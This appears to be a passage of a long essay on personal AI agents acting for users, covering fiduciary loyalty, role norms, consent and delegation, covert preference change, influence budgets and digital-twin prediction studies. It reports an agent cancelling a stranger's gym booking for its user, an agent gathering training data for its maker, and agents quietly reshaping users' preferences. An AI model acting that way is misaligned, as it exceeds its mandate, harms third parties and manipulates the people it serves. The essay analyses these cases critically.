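A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An agent is a fiduciary, so everything he does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. If a principal sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he may not charge her the full amount and keep the difference. Because of this duty, she does not have to foresee and forbid every way he might profit at her expense.

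Proposals for fiduciary AI would extend duties of this kind to software. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which cites work by Kolt and by Benthall and Shekman, lists duties of loyalty, care and obedience. It gives the example of an agent that goes beyond its user's task to collect training data for the company that made its model. That would be wrong even if the user got what she asked for.

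Riedl and Desai want developers to train for loyalty as well as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the aims AI companies have largely settled on. None of those three plainly covers a conflict between the user and the company running the agent. In the $450 purchase, for example, the agent did the task, and everything it told the user may have been true. Riedl and Desai also want agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that sellers know whom they are dealing with.

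Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the comparison with human agents has limits. A human agent agrees to serve the principal and can face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct, whereas software does neither. In practice, the duty would have to fall on the company, which has the conflicting interest. Meta's plan to take a cut of the transactions that Muse handles would put it in this position. Users can't see the offers an agent passed over, so someone else would need to be able to check them.

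Loyalty to the user wouldn't have helped the stranger at the gym, because the agent was, if anything, too single-minded in serving Bird. He wrote afterwards, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

### What a good assistant would do

A different proposal better protects people like the stranger. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an assistant should be guided by norms that fit its role, not only by its user's preferences. They argue against preference matching, the idea that a system serves a person well by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible.

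They accept preference matching for narrow jobs such as buying groceries. A shopper usually knows how much quality she would give up for a lower price, so a designer can capture her preferences in a reward function, a formula that scores the possible outcomes, and have the agent look for a high score. But a formula learned from her grocery shopping won't show how she would weigh a promotion against living near her mother.

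An assistant that helps with all areas of someone's life will face choices where that person has no settled ranking of the options, and preferences that change over the years or depend on what other people want. There may then be no single set of preferences to satisfy, so something else has to determine what the assistant should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant.

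In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or carry a preference over from one part of her life to another without good reason. When she has to choose between options that are hard to rank, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values and preferences too.

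Preferences still matter on this account, as information about how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of today's training already works this way, although developers describe it as matching human preferences. The people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than what they would personally want.

These norms set the limits that Bird never stated. A personal assistant whose boss asks about moving up a waiting list might ring the gym or look for another class, but wouldn't cross a stranger's name off the list. The boss couldn't waive that limit either, because it protects somebody else.

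Role norms mostly fit the idea of a mandate, since they guide an agent in cases its instructions don't cover. The two are in tension on one point, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Suppose the woman who is cutting down on sugar asks her agent for two packets of chocolate biscuits. If it refuses because health matters more to her, it is using a prediction about her values to overrule what she has just told it. Someone who thinks the agent's authority comes from her mandate would let it remind her of what she said in January, but would then require it to buy the biscuits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might agree, since they also want the assistant to respect her autonomy.

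They don't offer a final list of norms, and think everyone with a stake in these systems should negotiate the norms. A company that wrote them alone could define a good assistant as one that favours the company's partners.

### Objections to relying on consent

Many people set up an agent by connecting their accounts and accepting the terms, and few could list everything they have allowed. This blanket consent can still justify some of the agent's choices, because people often give valid permission without knowing the details. A woman who gives her keys to a house-sitter doesn't know which mugs he will use, and she can't complain about his choice of mug, though she could if he held a wedding there. Consent like hers covers the sorts of things the person could have foreseen, and most of a grocery agent's choices are of that sort.

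ASD's advice is stricter. It tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. Following it would have prevented the trouble at the gym, but would also rule out much of what companies now market personal agents for.

Narrower permissions lead to more requests for approval, and a user who gets thirty a day may start approving them unread. Even an attentive user may struggle to oversee an agent. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop in Valencia with thirty experts from universities, industry and government. They warn that agents can act faster than anyone could review, and that an agent's confident account of what it has done can lead people to trust it too readily. In their view, real oversight requires the power to intervene, enough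 information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and fixing problems. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but approving a forty-item basket late at night clearly falls short of that standard.

Abandoning consent wouldn't solve this. According to The Indian Express, research cited in a Wharton business school guide to agent adoption suggests that people prefer agents with moderate autonomy. Agents with too little seemed less useful, while those with too much made users feel less free and less in control. A good mandate can settle routine cases in advance, so that the agent asks only about steps that go beyond it, affect other people or can't be undone.

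The wording of those questions also matters. Bird would probably have said yes if the agent had asked whether to move him up the list, but almost certainly no if it had asked whether to cancel another member's booking.

Consent is harder to track when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the woman gives her agent $120 for Saturday's dinner. The agent passes $80 to a menu-planning agent, which places the order through a supermarket's agent. She has never heard of the menu planner, and if something goes wrong, she may see only the bags on her doorstep. Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only the final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier, and that another company may hold the records.

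Engineers usually reply that authority should decrease each time one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats delegation as adequate only if it records the chain and narrows what each later agent may do. The supermarket's agent could then spend at most $80, whatever the menu planner told it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it received. In one of these designs, withdrawing permission also takes effect along the chain. If the woman called off the dinner, the supermarket's agent would lose its permission for that order but keep the separate permission she had given it for the weekly shop.

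This is a good answer for budgets and deadlines, which are easy to write into a credential, but a less convincing one for reasons and context. If the woman wants no peanuts on Saturday because her nephew is coming, that fact has to reach the supermarket's agent too, and it may get lost on the way. An AI model may also choose the scope of the permission, and cryptography can stop that scope from growing but can't prevent it from being too broad to begin with. Credentials also depend on the other side checking them. The gym's software didn't check whose booking was being cancelled, so a limit in the agent's credentials might have made no difference.

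A mandate can also outlast the preference behind it. If the woman authorised a weekly chicken in January and gave up meat in March, her old instruction seems to entitle the agent to keep buying chicken until she cancels it. It probably does for the first week or two, because she can cancel at any time and the agent has no reason to suspect a change. After three weeks of vegetarian recipes, the agent has a good reason to ask. Its prediction that she has stopped eating meat can justify not buying the chicken while it checks with her, but doesn't authorise it to buy tofu instead. An agent generally needs less justification to pause than to act, at least when a delay does little harm.

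An end date also helps. If the permission for the chicken lapsed every three months unless she renewed it, an instruction she had forgotten couldn't stay in force for years. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* also argues for digital tools that let people revisit their plans for medical care over time. The case is harder when someone gives an instruction that she doesn't want to be able to cancel, such as an order never to buy her cigarettes, whatever she says later.

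Regular renewal won't catch every problem. If the woman has come to prefer the ready-made sauce, she will happily renew the order. Her consent will be recent, specific and well informed, but the agent's purchases will have helped to produce her preference.

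## The view that the user must endorse how the preference arose

Suppose that, after renewing her order for ready-made sauce in June, the woman scrolls back to February and realises that she hasn't made her own since the agent substituted the first jar. She might not mind. But if she is angry, pointing out that she likes the sauce or agreed to it doesn't answer her complaint, because both resulted from the substitution she is complaining about.

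On the third view, an agent may act on a user's preference only if she endorses how she came to have it. The other two views judge the agent by what the user now wants or agrees to, which works only if the agent hasn't shaped her wants. An agent that can influence its user can satisfy her by changing her preferences, without serving her any better than before.

Someone who thinks authorisation is enough may reply that manipulated consent was never valid. That handles crude cases, such as if the agent had falsely told her that home-made sauce was unsafe to get her to renew. But nobody lied to her or rushed her when she renewed in June. The influence came months earlier and changed what she wanted, without interfering with her act of agreeing. If that also makes her consent invalid, then valid consent depends on how the preference behind it arose, which is most of what the third view claims.

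### Two people who come to love jazz

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann uses two examples to separate how someone's values change from whether the new values are good. Daniel is bored by jazz, even at a concert with a friend who adores it. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it too. Elsa also starts out indifferent, but she joins a cult that venerates jazz and comes to love it because the cult uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members.

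Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that, so whatever is troubling about Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann suggests that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person determined it herself, including whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back.

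Ammann adds a harder case. Finley watches the videos a recommender system suggests, many of them about jazz, and within weeks is obsessed with it. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company chose what to show for its own commercial reasons, but Finley could have closed the app. Ammann thinks this case shares features with both of the others, and she offers her criterion only as a starting point.

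The sauce example is closest to Finley's case. The woman could have cancelled the sauce in any week, but it was hard for her to direct a change she hadn't noticed.

Ammann's "value change problem" is the problem of building AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A drawback of her criterion for legitimacy is that it would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone on earth against war, because nobody could stop the change halfway.

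### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will gave one of the most influential accounts of what makes a desire a person's own. *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will* (Speaks, 2009) explains the terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat crisps, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be her will. A dieter has a second-order volition if she wants to act on a desire for celery, rather than merely to have that desire.

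Frankfurt holds that a person's will is free when it conforms to her second-order volitions. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and she wants to act on the second desire. When she takes the drug, she acts on a desire she disowns. MIT OpenCourseWare notes contrast her with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one she acts on.

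A shopper who keeps buying chocolate biscuits may be a mild case of the unwilling addict. If she wishes she didn't want them, an agent that learns from her receipts will act on a desire she rejects.

But Frankfurt's test concerns how a person's desires fit together now, whatever produced them. Elsa passes it if the cult has also made her glad that she loves jazz. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a similar example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife was brought up to want to be obedient. She hates washing dishes and wishes she didn't mind. If higher-order desires have authority, she should try to stop minding, although her dislike of washing dishes seems much more her own than her wish to obey.

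Adding a third level of desire to check the second doesn't help, because the same influence may have shaped the third level too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that this leads to an infinite regress. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to a desire. Gary Watson called this answer arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

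### How a desire came about

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looks instead at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. The first is that she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. The second is that her lack of resistance isn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

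On this view, whether the woman's preference for the sauce is her own depends on what she would have said in February if she had been shown how the next four months would go. If she would have said that the sauce meant one less job to do, the preference is her own, even though she never thought about it at the time. If she would have told the agent to buy tomatoes, the preference isn't her own, however much she enjoys the sauce in June.

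Some preferences are suspect because the person couldn't bear to acknowledge how they arose. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they believe they can have. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately adjusts her wants to her situation, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to enjoy swimming.

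Elster thought that only adaptive preference formation undermines autonomy, but he admitted that he couldn't define autonomy well enough to explain why. Colburn proposes that it does so through covert influence, which means that the real explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The runner's preference for swimming doesn't depend on this kind of ignorance, because she knows exactly why she took it up and still wants to do it.

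By this standard, the woman could have come to prefer the jar in two quite different ways. If she says she got out of the habit of cooking and the jar saves her half an hour, she knows the explanation and it still holds. But suppose the agent stopped buying fresh tomatoes, and she now tells her friends that home-made sauce was never very nice. If she thinks so only because she no longer has the tomatoes, she is in the fox's position.

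Colburn says that independence requires freedom from covert influence, but doesn't claim that this is enough. An agent might change someone's preferences by means that would work just as well in the open, and she might never look into how they changed.

An agent can also interfere with a preference it did not create. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy depends on how a person keeps a desire as well as how they acquire it. If the woman had discovered the sauce at her sister's house, and the agent then filtered out every recipe that might tempt her to cook again, the agent would be holding her preference in place.

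### Coming to value something new

Daniel's case is difficult for anyone who judges a change by what the person wanted beforehand, because he used to find jazz boring. The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised this problem for experiences that transform people, such as becoming a parent. Choosing such an experience may look irrational by the person's old values and sensible by the new ones, and it isn't clear which set of values should decide.

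Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can change their values rationally. They do so by acting on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of the value they are trying to acquire. Suppose Daniel can't say what is good about jazz, but he can tell that his friend hears something in it that he doesn't. That gives him a reason to go to another concert.

An agent that predicts Daniel's preferences well could hinder his attempt to learn to love jazz. Suppose it uses his calendar and his watch's sleep data from the first concert to predict that he would be bored at another, so it books a comedy show instead. The prediction is correct, and he enjoys the comedy, but he never comes to love jazz. Daniel could tell the agent what he is trying to do, but that is harder for someone with only a faint idea that there might be more to a piece of music than she can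 hear.

### Which changes a system may cause

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish between preference change in general, permissible preference change and manipulation. They don't define each category separately, but they explain what the distinction depends on. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, and a preference-change preference is about how those preferences form. The woman may want to be someone who cooks, which is a meta-preference. She may also not want any shop to train her tastes, which is a preference-change preference she could hold even if she didn't care about cooking.

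Roughly, a preference change is permissible if it respects both the user's ordinary preferences and their meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues treat learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable, and induced addiction as unacceptable. They regard influence that doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice as manipulative, though the criteria for manipulation are disputed. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a vague wish to cook more doesn't entitle the agent to withhold the jar the user wants.

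Franklin and colleagues also weaken a common defence of nudges, which is that nudges influence only behaviour and leave people free to choose otherwise. They point out that behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them. If one of Sunstein's choice engines persuades a man to buy a small car, he may come to like small cars. He was free to refuse the car, but he may not have known that buying it could change his tastes.

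Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and ask how designers can limit that influence. They describe four layers of preferences: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, identity, and abstract values. The woman wants a biscuit now, is cutting down on sugar for her health, thinks of herself as a good cook, and values looking after her family. An agent could satisfy her short-term wants for a year while weakening her sense of herself as a cook.

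In their proposal, the system estimates what would be good for the person over time and pursues it, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict may build up between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move her preferences.
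- Epistemic integrity forbids it to make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what she wants. An agent couldn't persuade her that the jar has less salt than her own sauce if it has more, though it wouldn't have to correct her if she already thought so.
- Empowerment tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, which is a little misleading, because designers would write them and a particular user might not share them. For example, she may be happy to feel torn about biscuits.

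The coherence constraint is also not enough without the others. An agent could end the conflict over biscuits by helping her to eat fewer of them or by getting her to stop caring about her health. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend something like the first, but their formula measures only disagreement between the layers, which both would reduce. Christman makes a similar objection to theories that identify autonomy with having well-integrated desires, because thorough conditioning could make a person's whole life coherent.

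### The influence budget

Bounded influence is the most concrete of the five constraints. To apply it, a designer first picks a baseline, which is another way for the system to behave. The gap Δ(*t*) is the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences the user would be expected to have with the actual system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. The system must meet two conditions:

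- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, where δ is the largest gap allowed
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, where *B* is the influence budget for the whole period up to *T*

Suppose a designer measures the woman's preference as the share of pasta nights on which she would choose the jar if she also had fresh tomatoes. The baseline is an agent that keeps buying what she used to buy, which would leave her at 20 per cent. The gap starts at zero, and the designer allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points and a total of 50.

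| Week | Baseline | With the actual agent | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 60 |

The agent exceeds its budget in week 5, although her preferences haven't moved since week 3. The formula counts her distance from the baseline every week, so a lasting shift of 15 points adds another 15 to the total each week. The cap at each step also applies to the distance from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change, but if it were 12 points instead of 20, the agent would exceed it in week 3 even though it had never moved her by more than five points in a week.

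Penalizing the agent repeatedly for the same change has some merit. A change that lasts a year matters more than one that lasts a week, and an agent that helped her return to cooking would stop adding to its total. But any lasting shift will eventually reach any fixed limit, so a limit of 50 points is much stricter over a year than over a month. A designer could instead count only new movement, which would make the total here 15, but the agent could then keep a change in place indefinitely with no further penalty.

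The formula can also miss a change because it compares expected preferences, which are averages. If a policy were equally likely to move her to zero or to 40 per cent, the average would stay at 20 and the gap would be zero, even though the policy was certain to change her preference. A measure that compared the full distribution of outcomes would detect the change.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a large change, because a ten-point shift is trivial for pasta sauce but not for how often she wants to see her mother. The baseline matters as much as the measure. If she would have cooked less anyway because her son left, a good baseline would exclude that part of the change from the agent's effect. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted with a different agent, so the baseline is a prediction too.

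Someone also has to set the numbers. A company that earns a commission on the sauce has a reason to set a large budget for influence, and few users could say how many points of influence they want. Kanwal and Tran leave the measure, the baseline and the limits open, and say that each choice involves value judgements as well as research.

These problems would make it hard to certify that an agent had stayed within an acceptable budget, but they are less serious when comparing two versions of the same agent. If both are measured the same way against the same baseline, and one shifts people's preferences three times as far without serving them any better, a company can tell which to prefer without knowing the right value of *B*.

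### When approval is part of the effect

The reflective endorsement constraint has the weakness that the third view was supposed to avoid. It depends on whether the person approves of what happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end, which the system may have changed. Elsa, for example, would probably approve fully of what the cult did.

Part of the reply is that the constraints apply together. If bounded influence has kept her final preferences close to the baseline, the system is less likely to have produced her verdict. But even a small influence can be decisive when someone is undecided. Someone who was unsure about giving up cooking may need only a few jars to become content with having given it up.

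Another reply is to ask whether the person endorses the change before it happens. Daniel would pass this test, since he chose to keep listening, while Elsa might have fled if she had known what was coming. But people's earlier selves can be wrong, and giving them a veto raises the question of which version of a person an agent should serve.

A better test is to ask her now, after telling her how the desire arose. Christman later put his own view in these terms, asking whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on it in light of its history. This test detects influence that works only while it is hidden. It would miss conditioning so strong that the person still identifies with her desire after learning where it came from, a possibility Christman had already raised about a similar proposal.

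He therefore also requires that nothing has inhibited her reflection. This requirement handles Elsa's case, but someone else has to apply it, because she will insist that she is thinking clearly. The view then depends on both the user's endorsement and facts about how the preference arose, such as whether she could leave and whether anyone drugged her.

This is a real but limited concession, because an outsider can see that drugs and isolation damage people's judgement without judging the preference itself, such as a taste for jazz. Grocery agents rarely cause that kind of damage. A few months of ready-made sauce won't have damaged the woman's ability to look at her old orders and say whether she minds.

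### Changing people on purpose

Changing people's preferences is not wrong in itself. If it were, teaching and therapy would be suspect. A literature teacher who doesn't change her pupils' taste in books at all has probably failed, and a patient with a fear of lifts sees a therapist because he wants to stop preferring the stairs.

The third view easily allows the therapy, because the patient asked for the change and can stop going. Therapy may even make him more autonomous. Christman accepts that some people can't examine their own motives without it, and says therapy is a condition of autonomy for them.

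The method that forms a preference needn't be transparent either. Christman argues that for any process, however odd, one can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. Colburn considers a person who has failed to change himself openly and asks an expert in covert influence to change him. A smoker who hires a hypnotist does something similar. He can't observe the technique as it works, but he knows that he chose it and why.

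Young children are a harder case, because a six-year-old can't endorse being taught to read. A better justification than her later gratitude is that reading makes her more able to question what her teachers tell her, whereas indoctrination makes children less able to. Adults usually appeal to gratitude, but a child raised in Elsa's cult might be grateful too.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system's influence with that of a human tutor rather than with no teaching. An AI tutor could then change a pupil about as much as a person would, which seems right, although tutors differ a great deal. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention fails in cases such as addiction. If a man is gambling more every month, an agent that lets him carry on uses none of its influence budget, while one that helps him stop may quickly use it up. A designer could make recovery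 the baseline, but would then be deciding that gambling less is better for the man. It would be safer to let him decide, by asking the agent for help on a day when he wants to stop.

The most general objection is that hardly anyone's preferences would meet this requirement if their origins were fully examined. The woman may like her coffee because of an advertisement she saw in 1998. If the agent could buy only things she wanted for reasons she had examined and approved, it could not buy her coffee, and she would rightly feel that it had overruled her.

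The requirement is more plausible if it covers only changes that the agent or the company behind it helped cause. The agent did not influence her choice of coffee, so her standing order is enough. It did help cause her switch to ready-made sauce. It could use her orders since February to show her how that happened, disclose any commission on the sauce, and offer to buy tomatoes next week. If she reads this and still wants the jar, the agent should buy it.

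## How accurately systems predict what a person wants

Under all three views, an agent still has to predict some of what a person wants, but only the first makes the agent's right to act depend on whether the prediction is correct. Much of the evidence on how often such predictions are correct comes from digital twins, which are models built to answer questions as a particular person would.

### Building a twin and scoring it

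For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States 500 questions, which took them almost two and a half hours over four rounds. The questions covered personality, attitudes to money, reasoning puzzles and whether the person would buy particular products. The researchers held back 88 questions as a test. To make a twin of someone, they gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, a list of the other questions with that person's answers, and asked it to answer the test questions as that person. This is simpler than the medical predictor that Earp and colleagues propose, because the researchers didn't train the model further.

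The twins scored 71.7 per cent on average. On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if its answer matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale, its score falls in proportion to the error. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

People don't always agree with themselves either. When participants answered the test questions again at least two weeks later, their new answers scored 81.7 per cent against their old ones. It seems unfair to expect a model to predict a woman's answers better than she can repeat them, so researchers often divide the twin's score by the person's own:

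71.72 ÷ 81.72 ≈ 0.88

The 88 per cent is normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the twins got right. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent on the same test, because a guess on a scale is rarely out by the full length, and normalising raises that to 72 per cent. The twins therefore covered a little over half the distance between guessing and people's own consistency, which may be a more informative way to report the result.

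### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, asking about their childhood, family, work and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later.

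*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives normalised scores from an earlier version of the study. Twins given the interview scored 0.83 on the social survey, and 0.86 when also given other survey answers. Twins given only demographic details, such as age, race and political party, scored 0.74.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report raw scores, which count only exact matches on most questions. Predicting the most common answer for every participant would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. Twins given demographic details, such as age and party, were right 60.4 per cent of the time, about one point better. The interview raised the score to 69.4 per cent, and the interview and survey answers together raised it to 72.8 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for the participants themselves.

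The extra nine to twelve points are the best evidence that a model can learn something about an individual. The model may not need the whole two hours, since removing 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the score by only about two points. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### New questions, smaller gains

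Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped build the Twin-2K-500 dataset, gave it a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited its participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing news articles to computer programs that screen job applicants, and compared the participants with their digital twins on 164 outcomes.

Twins given all 500 answers scored 74.8 per cent and twins given only demographic details scored 74.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent.

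| Test | Guessing | Demographics only | Fullest data | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, social survey | 35% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues, 17 tasks | 59.2% | not tested | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, 19 new studies | 62.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

The 500 answers did help rank people against each other. Suppose two women with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic details might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full data might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point out, but the second pair has the women in the right order. Correlation measures this kind of agreement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The full data raised the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak.

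Part of the contrast with the interview study comes from the scoring. Exact matching gives a bland guess less credit than scoring by distance does, leaving more room for improvement. The newer model may also have helped, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none clearly better than GPT-4.1.

The main reason is probably how closely the data were related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. Many of the 19 new studies had no such link to the data the twins already had.

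A German result fits this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure from the new studies, though they tried 60 ways of building the twins.

A year of receipts gives the grocery agent directly relevant evidence about whether its user wants oat milk on Saturday, but very little basis for deciding whether to accept a wedding invitation for her.

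### Would she buy it?

The test most similar to a shopping agent's work asks people whether they would buy a product at a given price, such as 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used 30 people and 20 products from Twin-2K-500, for a total of 600 decisions. The participants made each decision twice and gave the same answer both times in 85 per cent of cases.

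Given each person's full survey history, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, correctly predicted 57 per cent of the first set of decisions and 56 per cent of the second. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. The researchers then used software to search for the most useful clues in data on other people and other products. It selected two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, which it derived from seven survey answers. With these traits and some rules for applying them, the same model got 62 to 63 per cent. None of the other models the researchers tried, including the larger GPT-5.4, did detectably better from the full history.

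A short, relevant profile can be more useful than a long one, but the gains from better organisation are modest so far. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) reorganised the survey histories of 100 people into their background, how they make decisions and what they value. This improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points over the raw history, mostly on the pricing questions.

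If an agent has a 63 per cent chance of being right that its user wants the juice, the expected loss from buying it is 0.37 × $9.43, or about $3.49. If a question again costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, the agent should ask. Buying without asking would be justified only if the agent were right at least about 95 per cent of the time, which is more often than these people agreed with themselves.

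An agent could be 95 per cent accurate in predicting that a person wants something she buys every week, and it shouldn't need to ask her about that. But it needs a way to identify which of its predictions are that accurate. The scores in these studies are mostly averages over many questions, and an average doesn't give the probability that she wants a particular carton of juice.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

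Digital twins can also reproduce how a group behaves while mispredicting the individuals they model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One experiment described the same choice to some people in terms of gains and to others in terms of losses. Both people and twins took more risks when the choice was described in terms of losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, which is a fairly good match.

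Wang and colleagues then checked whether, among people who had read the same version, those who were unusually willing to take the risk had twins that were also unusually willing. The correlation was 0.003, and the median across the experiments was 0.028. Even in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, adding the twins' predictions could help a researcher no more than recruiting about 7 per cent more people.

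Some of this error is noise, since nobody could reliably predict an answer that the person would change two weeks later. But a personal agent serves one user, so it can't rely on a model that is accurate only about groups, as a market researcher can.

Models often predict something close to the average when they have little information about a person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait, and they often placed people at the extremes near the centre of the scale.

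Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, eight people out of ten score 3, one scores 1 and one scores 5. A model that predicts 3 for everybody is exactly right for eight people and off by half the scale for the other two. Its average accuracy on the distance measure is 90 per cent, even though it has learned nothing about any individual.

The models in the Facebook test were fairly old. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores directly, it could often give answers that matched them, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so much of the difficulty seems to be inferring personality from posts. That is a problem for medical predictors that would rely on emails and social media.

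One question in Twin-2K-500 is even closer to the task of those predictors. Participants could take a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it. About 45 per cent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of the twins did, so at least nine in ten of the people who refused had a twin that accepted. A predictor is most useful to a hospital for patients who would refuse a treatment, because the hospital would probably offer it to the others anyway.

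Predictions can also be less accurate for some groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Richer data may help. In the interview study, the gap in accuracy between political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2 when twins were given interview and survey data instead of demographic details. The remaining gap was about the same as the gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

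### How well relatives do

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives and other surrogates were wrong about patients' end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases. In another study it cites, relatives correctly identified whether the patient would want to take part in research only a little over half the time.

These figures can't be compared directly with the twins' scores, because the questions and scoring differ. But they show that a medical predictor could be wrong quite often and still be an improvement. A relative and a model may also be wrong in different cases. A daughter might be poor at guessing what most 80-year-olds want but remember that her father refused every vaccine he was offered, so a family that uses both her knowledge and a model's prediction could do better than with either alone.

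### From survey answers to real choices

Most of these tests score a model on how well it predicts what people say. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, calls the interview study the strongest evidence available on how well a model can match a particular person. It also notes that the study compares recorded answers to questionnaires and short tasks, and doesn't follow anyone's behaviour over time.

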